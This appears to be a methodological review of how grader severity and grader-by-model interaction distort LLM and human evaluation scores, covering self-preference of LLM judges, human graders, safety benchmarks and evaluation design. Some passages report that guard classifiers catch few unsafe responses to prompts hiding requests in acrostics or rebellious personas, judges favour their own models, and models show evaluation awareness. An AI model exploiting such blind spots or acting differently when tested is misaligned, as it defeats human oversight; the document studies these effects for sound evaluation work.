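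All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controls for judge severity and selection quality, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 when the study excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly all selections similar scores. Self-preference again varied widely between judges.

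The study argues that this result counts against familiarity as the explanation, since a judge's own choices should feel familiar to it. That argument is fairly weak, because the judges read the same prewritten sentences no matter who had selected them, and the study did not measure how predictable the judges found the text.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labelled either as their own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own. The selection's true source had no detectable effect, partly because the study had matched the selections on their blind scores. Compared with those scores, six judges raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only those labelled as their own and did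 not lower the others, GPT-5.5 lowered only those labelled as another model's and did not raise its "own", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

Labels had a smaller and less uniform effect on 90 research proposals, which the judges rated from 1 to 10. An "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

If judges can see which model wrote each answer, the names can create own-model interaction even when the answers are equally good. Hiding the names removes this cause, although a judge may still guess the author from the text.

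### Serving route and model family

Part of the measured interaction could come from the service that runs a judge rather than the judge itself. Anand tested this by running the same judge model through two providers. The difference between the two copies' interactions was only 1.4% to 5.0% as large as the difference between those of distinct current models. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore depends on which model is judging.

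The judge's family matters much more, as the 2.17-fold ratio among Anand's open-weight judges showed. But that panel had only five judges, and one family had just one judge.

Judge families can also disagree without favouring their own models. Two judges from the same family may agree because they both overrate another company's model. This would create interaction between judge families and evaluated models, and may be one reason self-preference explains so little of the total. Judges in a family may share training data, errors, habits of style or something else, and the ratio does not show which of these matters.

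### Length

In Anand's study, longer answers tended to get higher scores on the three public item sets. The correlation between length and score within an item ranged from 0.21 to 0.25, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. The correlation was close to zero (−0.004) on the screened items, many of which set explicit limits on format or length.

A bias that all judges share equally, such as a preference for longer answers, counts as model quality. A length preference contributes to the interaction only if its strength differs between judges. Suppose model A's answers are 200 words longer than model B's, and most judges add 0.2 points per 100 extra words. If one judge ignores length, the gap between its scores for the two models will be 0.4 points smaller than the other judges' gap, and only that difference is interaction. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*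 (2026) reports that the Skywork judge lacked a length bias that three other judges had.

As in Kishore's simulation, the judges' shared preference for longer answers also inflates reliability. If length accounts for 15% of the model variance on MT-Bench and an evaluator treats all of that as bias, removing it would lower Anand's nine-judge ceiling from 0.60 to about 0.56. But some longer answers may deserve their higher scores, and an evaluator can't tell how many from the judges' scores alone.

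## Interaction among human graders

Several of the studies above use human ratings to decide whether an LLM judge is biased. But human ratings also combine the effects of model quality, grader severity and grader-by-model interaction. People can disagree more than LLM judges do about which model is better.

### Three graders and eight models

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion in a sentence with one to five emojis. For 290 Bangla sentences, three fluent speakers scored from 1 to 5 how well the emojis captured the emotion. Every grader scored every model on every sentence, giving 6,960 scores.

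The graders gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, while the eight models' averages were all within 0.34 points of one another. Because the design is crossed, these differences in severity do not affect comparisons between the models.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 11.85 |
| Graders | 2 | 1,345.16 |
| Model × grader | 14 | 20.25 |
| Residual | 4,046 | 0.64 |

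In the eight-by-three table of averages, graders account for 88% of the sum of squares, interaction for 9% and models for 3%. In the MT-Bench table with five LLM judges, the judges account for 35%, interaction for 22% and models for 43%.

To test whether the models differ, an analyst computes the F statistic, which is the models' mean square divided by the value expected if they were all equally good. Dividing by the residual mean square gives F = 18.62 (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Dividing by the model × grader interaction mean square gives F = 0.59 (p = 0.76), which is no evidence of a difference.

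The expected mean squares show why the results differ. If the graders are a random sample, and leaving out a small term for items that suit particular models, they are

models: V(residual) + 290 × V(model × grader) + 870 × V(model)

model × grader: V(residual) + 290 × V(model × grader)

residual: V(residual).

To test a claim about Bangla speakers in general, the mean square for models should be divided by the model × grader mean square, the only one with the same expected value when V(model) is zero. Dividing by the residual mean square would give a large F even for equally good models if the graders disagreed enough about them.

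The residual mean square is the right denominator for F if the claim concerns only these three graders. For each model, the grader-by-model interactions then sum to zero across the graders by definition, so they add nothing to the mean square for models. F = 18.62 therefore shows that this panel, taken together, scored some models higher than others. A leaderboard usually implies that the differences would also hold for other graders.

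Comparisons between pairs of models show the same contrast. Differences are significant in 19 of the 28 pairs when the test treats sentences as the sample, but in none when it treats graders as the sample. All three graders agreed on the better model in only five pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each had chosen at random.

With three graders, the test can detect only large differences, so this result doesn't prove that the models are equally good. With 7 and 14 degrees of freedom, F must exceed about 2.76 to be significant at the 5% level, so the models' averages would have had to be about twice as spread out as they were.

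Differences in how the graders used the scale can't explain the interaction, because the graders ranked the models in different orders. Kendall's tau for the three pairs of graders was −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. Leaving out one grader changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came anywhere from first to last.

Some of the graders' disagreement was about length. For each extra emoji, one grader added 0.329 points, another added 0.085 and the third subtracted 0.024. Gemma 3 27B, which came first, used about 2.4 more emojis per sentence than Grok 4 Fast, which came last. At those rates, length alone would change Gemma's score relative to Grok's by 0.78, 0.20 and −0.06 points, or 0.31 on average, nearly the whole gap between the two models. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first.

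They estimate that a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 would take 27 graders, but that may be too few. Their figures imply that they used the variance of the eight observed averages, about 0.012, as the real variance between models, although it also includes variance from interaction. Subtracting the interaction variance gives roughly (11.85 − 20.25)/870 = −0.01, so these data show no real difference between models that a larger panel could confirm.

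Analysts make a related mistake when they treat ratings as independent although each person rated many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled human ratings to simulate comparisons between a model and a slightly worse one. In one data set, the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation used the same graders throughout, but 0.019 when it drew new graders for each conversation. In another data set, people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

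### Experts, crowd workers and LLM judges

Anand compared human and LLM graders on the news summaries in SummEval, which had three expert and five crowd-worker graders. Dividing the model × grader variance by the model variance gives the amount of interaction per unit of signal. The single-grader ceiling is 1 / (1 + this ratio).

| Graders | Interaction per unit of signal | Single-grader ceiling |
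|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On this measure, LLM judges agree with one another about the systems more than experts do. The comparison covers one quality dimension of one older summarisation task, and Anand thinks it probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are. They may also agree because they share errors. A small error could change the figure for crowd workers a lot, because it is a ratio of two tiny numbers, with a model variance of only about 0.002.

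The experts' figure may be too favourable as well. Narayanan (2026) reports in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that the experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The crowd workers rated once, without seeing other people's scores.

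Narayanan found that one crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The workers agreed about which news articles had good summaries, but not about which systems wrote good ones. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings, while differences between systems explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. In the experts' ratings, differences between systems explained 18% to 34%. The crowd's average rating is therefore reliable for comparing individual summaries, with a coefficient of about 0.83, but nearly useless for comparing systems.

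An LLM judge's measured agreement with people can depend heavily on which of these groups serves as the standard. Scores from Qwen 2.5 32B correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. This difference between experts and crowd may help explain why Cong and colleagues found closer agreement between people and LLMs on SummEval when they kept only the experts and the larger LLMs. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts are right, and the two groups followed different procedures, which may have caused some of the gap.

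### Who grades which output

Having every grader grade every output usually costs too much, so the organisers must assign outputs to graders, and the assignment can change the ranking of the systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the type and severity of the errors into a score. For each document, the same three translators graded every system's output. They came from a pool of seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese.

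Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They then took pairs of studies with the same design and calculated the stable ranking probability, which is how often every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second.

If outputs are assigned to translators without a rule, one system may happen to get the most lenient translators. Giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system balances severity across systems. Giving each translator all the systems' outputs for the same document also cancels the translator's reaction to that document, such as a strict view of how legal texts should read. This design worked best overall, and for English–German it roughly doubled stability compared with no rule.

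Grouping by document doesn't remove a translator's preference for one system's style. Standardising each translator's scores helped most when the assignment was poor, because it removed differences in how harshly translators scored that a better assignment would have cancelled.

Dividing the work evenly between translators made the English–German rankings more stable but the English–Chinese rankings less stable. The English–Chinese translators agreed more about the overall ranking than the English–German translators did (average tau of 0.85 against 0.69), but less about single documents (0.29 against 0.40). Riley and colleagues suggest that any few of the English–Chinese translators could therefore do most of the work and reach much the same ranking.

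With a fixed budget, grading many documents once gave more stable rankings than grading half as many twice. This is compatible with the single-grader ceiling, because interaction averages out over all the graders who score a system, even if only one grader scores each output. The simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators, so the stability of their rankings does not show whether different translators would produce the same ranking.

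### Correcting human scores for severity

If graders were assigned unevenly, an analyst can estimate each grader's severity and adjust for it afterwards. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to summary ratings that OpenAI collected for research published in 2020. Fifteen trained graders scored news summaries from 19 sources on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. The sources included language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

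T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute much of the change to the graders. Severe graders had scored one of the two models, and one of those graders tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

If the corrected ranking is right, the raw scores hid much of the benefit of training with human feedback. But there is reason to doubt that ranking. Most graders scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so much of the difference in severity between graders should already have cancelled out in the raw averages.

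The correction also used a separate Rasch model for each source, because a joint model with a term for the source could not be estimated. Each fit measures a grader's severity towards one source, which mixes general severity with grader-by-model interaction. Separate fits also lack a common zero point unless the analyst supplies one, for instance by fixing each grader's severity at the same value in every fit. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that a correction can change which model looks best, but not that the new order is right.

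Differences in severity can also make graders appear to disagree when they don't. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), people rated dialogues they had not taken part in. When the analysis ignored severity, the reliability of a single rating was zero for most qualities, even though the graders tended to rank the dialogues similarly. Adjusting for severity helps in such cases, but it could not have made the three emoji graders agree.

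### Groups that prefer different models

Disagreement can also run between whole groups of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) made such differences easier to study by linking ratings from 1,500 people in many countries to detailed profiles. A larger study, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant talked with two unnamed models at once and then chose the better one or declared a tie. The statistical model for these choices sets the advantage of model A over model B for a given person equal to

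difference in overall skill + (difference in group adjustments)/√3.

Every model has an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation, and a person's three adjustments are added together. These adjustments are grader-by-model interactions, estimated for groups instead of individuals.

Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

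Shifts in rank can exaggerate these differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a small change in preference could move them several places. The participants also chose their own topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, some of the age effect could reflect how well the models handle those topics rather than what each age group prefers.

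In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, neither age nor gender significantly changed the models' ranking. Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, but the models' scores were close in every country.

Expert and non-expert graders can reach opposite verdicts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers and language models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers trained in graduate creative writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers judged the passages without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often they chose the AI's passage for its writing quality. The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.

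| AI system | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Further trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, the two groups disagreed about whether it or the human wrote better, so a mixed panel's result would depend on its share of trained writers. The AI would win 42% of comparisons if half the readers were trained writers, and 54% if a tenth were. After the AI was trained further, both groups preferred its writing, and the interaction affected only the size of its lead.

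### Taste or error

Whether such interactions are errors depends on what the score is meant to measure. If an evaluator wants to know which model people will like, each grader is the authority on their own preferences, so removing the interaction would hide real differences in preference. The evaluator can instead report results for each group of graders separately or weight the groups to match a stated population, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data.

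Other questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the reader. If two graders disagree about whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from the article, one of them is wrong. Averaging a careful grader's score with a careless one's reduces the error but doesn't remove it, while checking the article would settle the disagreement.

Many rubrics mix taste with error. For example, a grader may reward extra emojis because they find them more expressive. That is taste if the benchmark measures what people enjoy, but error if the instructions ask only whether the emojis match the emotion. "Writing quality" is also ambiguous. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while another, mostly experts, cared more about how a text developed its themes. Such differences could explain why studies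 of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions, even if neither group misread the texts.

Replicates help separate a stable preference from noise, as they do for LLM judges. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could shift what graders prefer, but they have not yet tested this. If the conditions affected all graders in the same way, averaging would not remove the shift.

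A stable preference isn't necessarily legitimate, since a grader can miss the same kind of mistake every time. Evaluators can also point out the relevant fact and ask the grader again. A grader who preferred a summary may change their mind on learning that it contains an invented quotation, whereas one who likes plain prose should keep that preference.

Agreement between graders can't replace these checks. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the general readers barely agreed about the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had expected low agreement because tastes vary. Careless reading would also produce a low kappa, and only repeated judgments from the same readers could distinguish it from differences in taste.

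## What interaction does to safety scores

Safety scores depend heavily on the grader, even though a safety evaluation usually asks whether a response breaks a written policy, which should leave less room for taste than judging writing quality. If 94 of a model's 100 responses are clearly safe and six are borderline, a strict judge might mark all six as unsafe and a lenient judge only one. The two judges would agree on 95% of the responses but report unsafe rates of 6% and 1%.

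Suppose a second model has only two borderline responses. The strict judge marks both as unsafe and the lenient judge marks neither, so the gap between the models is four points under the strict judge and one point under the lenient judge. Strictness changes verdicts only on borderline responses, so it matters more for a model that produces many of them. The change in the gap is an interaction in the raw rates, even though neither judge favours either model.

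Evaluators also tend to compare safety scores with a fixed limit. If the limit is 3%, the first model passes under the lenient judge and fails under the strict one. Such comparisons are subject to absolute error, which includes the grader's severity as well as the interaction.

### AILuminate

Messing measured these effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the variance came mostly from borderline cases, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, the item × judge interaction made up 16.7%, and the interaction between judges and the wording of their instructions made up 12.4%, for a total of 73%. No single judge is responsible for this total, which stays between 68% and 83%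 when any one judge is left out.

These are shares of the variance of an average over 141 responses, and averaging has already shrunk the item × judge part. Solving Messing's formula for the variance in a single verdict gives an item × judge part about 50 times as large as the part from judges' general strictness, and more than twice as large as the part from differences between responses that all the judges recognise. General strictness has the largest share of the average's variance only because adding responses does not reduce it.

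An "item" here is one model's response to one request, so the 16.7% includes any judge-by-model interaction without separating it out. Messing lists this as a limitation of the method.

The study had four models, with about 35 usable responses each. If just 3% of the item × judge variance came from judges treating whole models differently, it would add about as much error to a model's average as the other 97%, which averages out over the 35 responses. Because all four models answered the same requests, an analyst could estimate this share by refitting the same verdicts with separate terms for the request and the model.

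### MindEval

The results from Zhu and colleagues on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, allow a grader-by-model analysis. Each session has ten turns and receives a score from 1 to 5 that combines empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. The paper does not report safety separately, so some of the disagreement below may concern the other two qualities. The average scores come from the paper. For illustration, this report adds the means of those scores, the decomposition and a threshold of 3.5, with scores that reach it in bold.

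| Evaluated model | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge | Llama judge | Qwen judge | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **4.72** | **4.05** | **4.84** | **4.67** | **3.86** | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | **3.95** | **3.76** | 3.39 | **4.51** | **4.04** | 3.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | **3.91** | **3.63** | 3.31 | **4.49** | **3.90** | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00 | 3.16 | 2.85 | **4.29** | **3.70** | 3.40 |
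| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.69 | 2.32 | 1.74 | 3.38 | 3.26 | 2.48 |
| Judge mean | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.23 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 3.62 |

Four of the five judges rank the models in the same order. But one model passes under the Claude judge, three pass under the Gemini and GPT judges, and four pass under the Llama and Qwen judges. An evaluator who checked only the rankings would miss how much the choice of judge affects the number of models that pass.

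Correcting for severity, by subtracting each judge's general leniency or harshness, resolves part of the disagreement. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then pass under all five judges. The Llama and Qwen judges still pass Llama 3.3 70B while the other three fail it, because those two give the models more similar scores. The correction also gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an impossible 5.23 out of 5 under its own judge, which shows that a constant offset describes that judge poorly.

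Models account for 63% of the sum of squares in this table, judges for 20% and interaction for 17%. With unlimited sessions, a score from one randomly chosen judge would have a standard error of about 0.56 points, and the index of dependability for one judge would be 0.62, compared with a generalizability coefficient of 0.74. These estimates are rough because they come from only five models and five judges.

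| Judge | Slope | Interaction with own model | After slope correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.58 | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| GPT | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Claude | 1.46 | +0.80 | +0.43 |
| Llama | 0.68 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Qwen | 0.36 | +0.65 | −0.08 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by 1.45 points under the Claude judge and trails it by 0.18 under the Qwen judge. Its average lead under the four judges other than Claude is 0.26 points. Because the Claude judge spreads its scores widely, slopes explain nearly half of its tilt towards its own model, but +0.43 remains. Sampling error can't explain that much, since the 95% intervals for single cells extend less than 0.1 points either way on average. The Claude judge's scores for the five models account for two thirds of the interaction that slopes leave unexplained.

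As on MT-Bench, the judge's high score for its own model steepens the judge's slope. Leaving that score out of the fit doubles the remainder to +0.86, although the line must then be extrapolated half a point beyond the next-best model. The remainder is positive either way, but its size is uncertain. The table does not show that the Claude judge is wrong. Three other judges also ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and the Claude judge may have noticed real strengths that they undervalued.

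After the slope correction, the GPT judge's preference for its own model stood out on MT-Bench, while the Claude judge's was small. A judge that shows no preference for its own model on general questions may therefore show one in simulated therapy.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

Changing only the judge's prompt can also change a harm rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts that defined harm in the same way. Each prompt asked for either a verdict on each claim or one overall verdict, and either gave the judge an expert persona or did not. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

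| Evaluated model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

With a limit of 10%, one model would fail under the most lenient prompt and four under the strictest. Much of this variation came from wording alone. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 points between prompts with the same structure and framing. The models' rankings were more stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the prompt.

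Treating the 12 prompts as 12 graders and double-centring Zhang's table (another calculation not in the paper) attributes 71% of the sum of squares to models, 18% to prompts and 11% to interaction. About 82% of that interaction fits the pattern Tukey's test is designed to detect, in which a stricter prompt widens every gap between models by the same proportion. The same pattern explained about 1% of the interaction on MT-Bench. Differences in strictness therefore produce most of the interaction in these harm rates, as in the example of the borderline responses.

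Switching the judge from claim-by-claim to overall verdicts lowered MiniMax M2's harm rate from 2.8% to 0.4% but raised the average for the other five models. A general change in strictness can't move models' harm rates in opposite directions, so the judge must have treated something in MiniMax M2's responses differently under the two kinds of prompt.

A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, and their harm rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Copyright could account for about ten of the 12 points by which the average harm rate across all six models changed. The instability therefore applies much less to requests concerning weapons or cybercrime. Sonnet judged no response to the harassment requests harmful under any prompt.

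These results need not conflict with Messing's, in which the wording of the judge's instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on its own. That figure covers only the effect common to all three judges. The interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%, which means that a new wording changed different judges' scores by different amounts. Zhang's main experiment has only one judge, so its swings combine the common effect with an effect specific to Sonnet, and another judge's scores might vary differently across the same 12 prompts.

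A supplementary experiment used three judges but gave each prompt to only one of them, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt. GLM-5 received the third wording of every prompt, and its average harm rate was 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2 on other prompts. With the same prompts, Sonnet was about three points stricter than either of the other judges. In the main experiment, its average harm rate was 17.0% on the prompts that went to GLM-5 and 11.6% on those that went to MiniMax M2. GLM-5 had the highest rate in the supplementary experiment only because it received the strictest wordings.

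Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt gives the most accurate harm rate.

### Judges that miss different failures

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with reference labels. They gave four models 8,877 Chinese prompts that disguised risky requests, for example by hiding the message in the first characters of successive lines. Seven models built for safety classification then judged the responses. Three other language models supplied the reference labels, a fourth settled their disagreements, and human experts audited a sample.

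20% of the responses were unsafe according to the reference labels. The last column below shows the unsafe rate each judge would report, calculated from its two error rates.

| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Implied unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
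| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

(Qwen3Guard can also label a response as disputed. The table counts those verdicts as safe, and counting them as unsafe would raise its implied rate to 24%.)

YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the true rate, even though it misses more than a third of the unsafe responses, because its false alarms happen to offset the misses. With a different mix of responses, the two kinds of error would no longer balance.

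An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct a reported rate with the formula

true unsafe rate = (reported rate − share of safe responses flagged) / (share of unsafe responses caught − share of safe responses flagged).

This works only if the judge has the same error rates for every model. In the benchmark, these rates depended on how the prompt disguised the request. When a model had to generate lines whose first characters spelled a risky phrase, the judges caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe responses. Most judges were much better at catching unsafe responses to prompts that gave the model a rebellious persona.

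The models also failed in different ways. Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe responses to 59.6% of prompts with one such persona, whereas Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 resisted personas fairly well but failed on hidden messages. Suppose two models are both unsafe 20% of the time, the first always with hidden messages and the second always with personas. A judge that catches 10% of the hidden-message failures and 60% of the persona failures, and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, would report an unsafe rate of 6% for the first model and 16% for the second. This grader-by-model interaction would arise even if the judge had no bias toward either model.

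Yang and colleagues do not break down the judges' errors by evaluated model. They released every verdict with the model's name and the reference label, so another researcher could tabulate the errors for each of the seven judges on each of the four models. The table would show, for instance, whether Qwen3Guard is more lenient toward Qwen3.5 than the other judges are.

The reference labels also have limits. One of the models that supplied them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, belongs to the same family as an evaluated model. The labels also follow a strict internal policy that counts a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, so YuFeng-XGuard's "safe" verdict on that translation is counted as an error. Some apparent errors may therefore reflect a different policy rather than a failure to understand the response.

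### Graders in system cards and public audits

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic relies partly on an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the method, one model probes the evaluated model in simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores the evaluated model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions. OpenAI's evaluations hub describes an autograder that checks, among other things, whether a model's output is unsafe.

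Some published figures depend on a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measure from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card in which a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far a model's awareness of being tested shapes its choices. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. A judge that scored every transcript one point higher would move those scored 5 up to 6, which would change the gap between the models unless both had the same share of 5s.

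Other safety scores are compared with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how well models can run influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between models. If a language model grades such a test, how harshly it grades affects whether the score falls in that range.

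Comparisons between a developer's own models are less affected by the grader. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that it responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. If one grader scored both models, part of its severity and probably some of its interaction cancel. Less cancels in a comparison with another company's model, which matters when a developer's own model is the judge, because GPT-5 has been found to overrate its own medical answers on HealthBench.

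*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude models judge a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. The September card for Mythos 5.1 also has a section on self-recognition bias. Changing only the label isolates a judge's reaction to the name, but it can't detect a preference for Claude's style or a tendency to share Claude's errors.

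No system card from 2026 seems to have several judges score the same set of models and report the judge-by-model interaction, though one may contain such an analysis, since these documents can exceed 200 pages. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies and found no benchmark that separates the variance due to interactions.

Graders differ on coding sessions as well as chat responses. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models score 2,904 records of coding sessions, from 1 to 10, for failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Some models were consistently harsher than others. A company that raises an alarm above a fixed score would therefore get more alarms with some monitors than with others, even for the same coding agent.

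MLCommons used a panel of judges to grade responses in AILuminate version 1.0. Since version 1.2, it has used a single evaluator for every model, which it trained itself and which always gives the same output for the same input. This removes the noise between repeated gradings, but if the evaluator is unusually lenient towards one model's way of refusing, the same error will recur on every run.

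## Designing an evaluation that can separate the three parts

Statistical analysis cannot separate model quality, grader severity and grader-by-model interaction if the evaluation did not collect the scores that distinguish them. A workable procedure is to run a small pilot in which every grader scores every model, estimate the variance components, use them to project the error of other designs, and spend the main budget on the design with the lowest projected error.

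### What each design can identify

| Design | Severity | Grader-by-model interaction | Noise between repeated gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one run | No | No | No |
| One grader, repeated runs | No | No | Yes |
| Full crossing, one run | Yes | Yes, given many items | No, mixed with reactions to single answers |
| Full crossing, repeated runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse but linked, one run | Only by assuming no interaction | Barely, unless there are spare links | No |

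Every design in the table measures a grader's severity relative to the other graders, so none of them can detect a bias that all the graders share without reference scores.

Linking ten models and five graders takes at least 14 of the 50 cells in the table. The additive model has 14 free parameters, so it fits those 14 cells perfectly, however large the interactions are. Each additional cell provides one check on the assumption that there are no interactions.

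*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) kept the number of pairwise comparisons fixed and varied how many pairs of models they covered. When they covered only the 4.4% of pairs needed to link all the models, the results correlated at 0.613 with those of the full design. The correlation rose above 0.8 when they covered modestly more pairs. These links were between models, not between judges and models, but the result favours spreading a fixed number of gradings widely.

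### Running the pilot

Messing recommends a pilot that uses a broad set of plausible judges and varies everything that will vary in the real evaluation. In one test, a pilot led to the same broad guidance as a full run eight times its size. To compare models, an evaluator also needs to include several models in the pilot and add a separate term for each model-judge pair to the analysis, which Messing's decomposition lacks.

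A pilot with eight models, 20 items, five judges and two runs takes 1,600 judge calls. The interaction mean square then has 7 × 4 = 28 degrees of freedom, so its standard error is about 27% of its value if the effects are normally distributed. Adding models or judges would reduce that percentage, but adding items would not.

Several faults can spoil a pilot without producing an error message. Anand's judges, for example, looked perfectly consistent because the service was returning stored replies. Identical scores don't prove caching, because a judge that returns one digit will often repeat itself. Anand noticed the problem because the same response identifiers kept recurring in the logs. Evaluators should log these identifiers and turn off response caching before they estimate noise.

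Judges can also drop out unnoticed. Some of Anand's reasoning models used up their token allowance before giving a score and returned empty replies. Awuni and colleagues excluded Falcon 40B as a judge because it declared ties in 88.5% of cases, against an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. They set the exclusion criteria before calculating any family preference, so those results could not influence which judges they kept.

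The effect of a faulty prompt can look like genuine sensitivity to wording. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it did not measure the same thing as the others.

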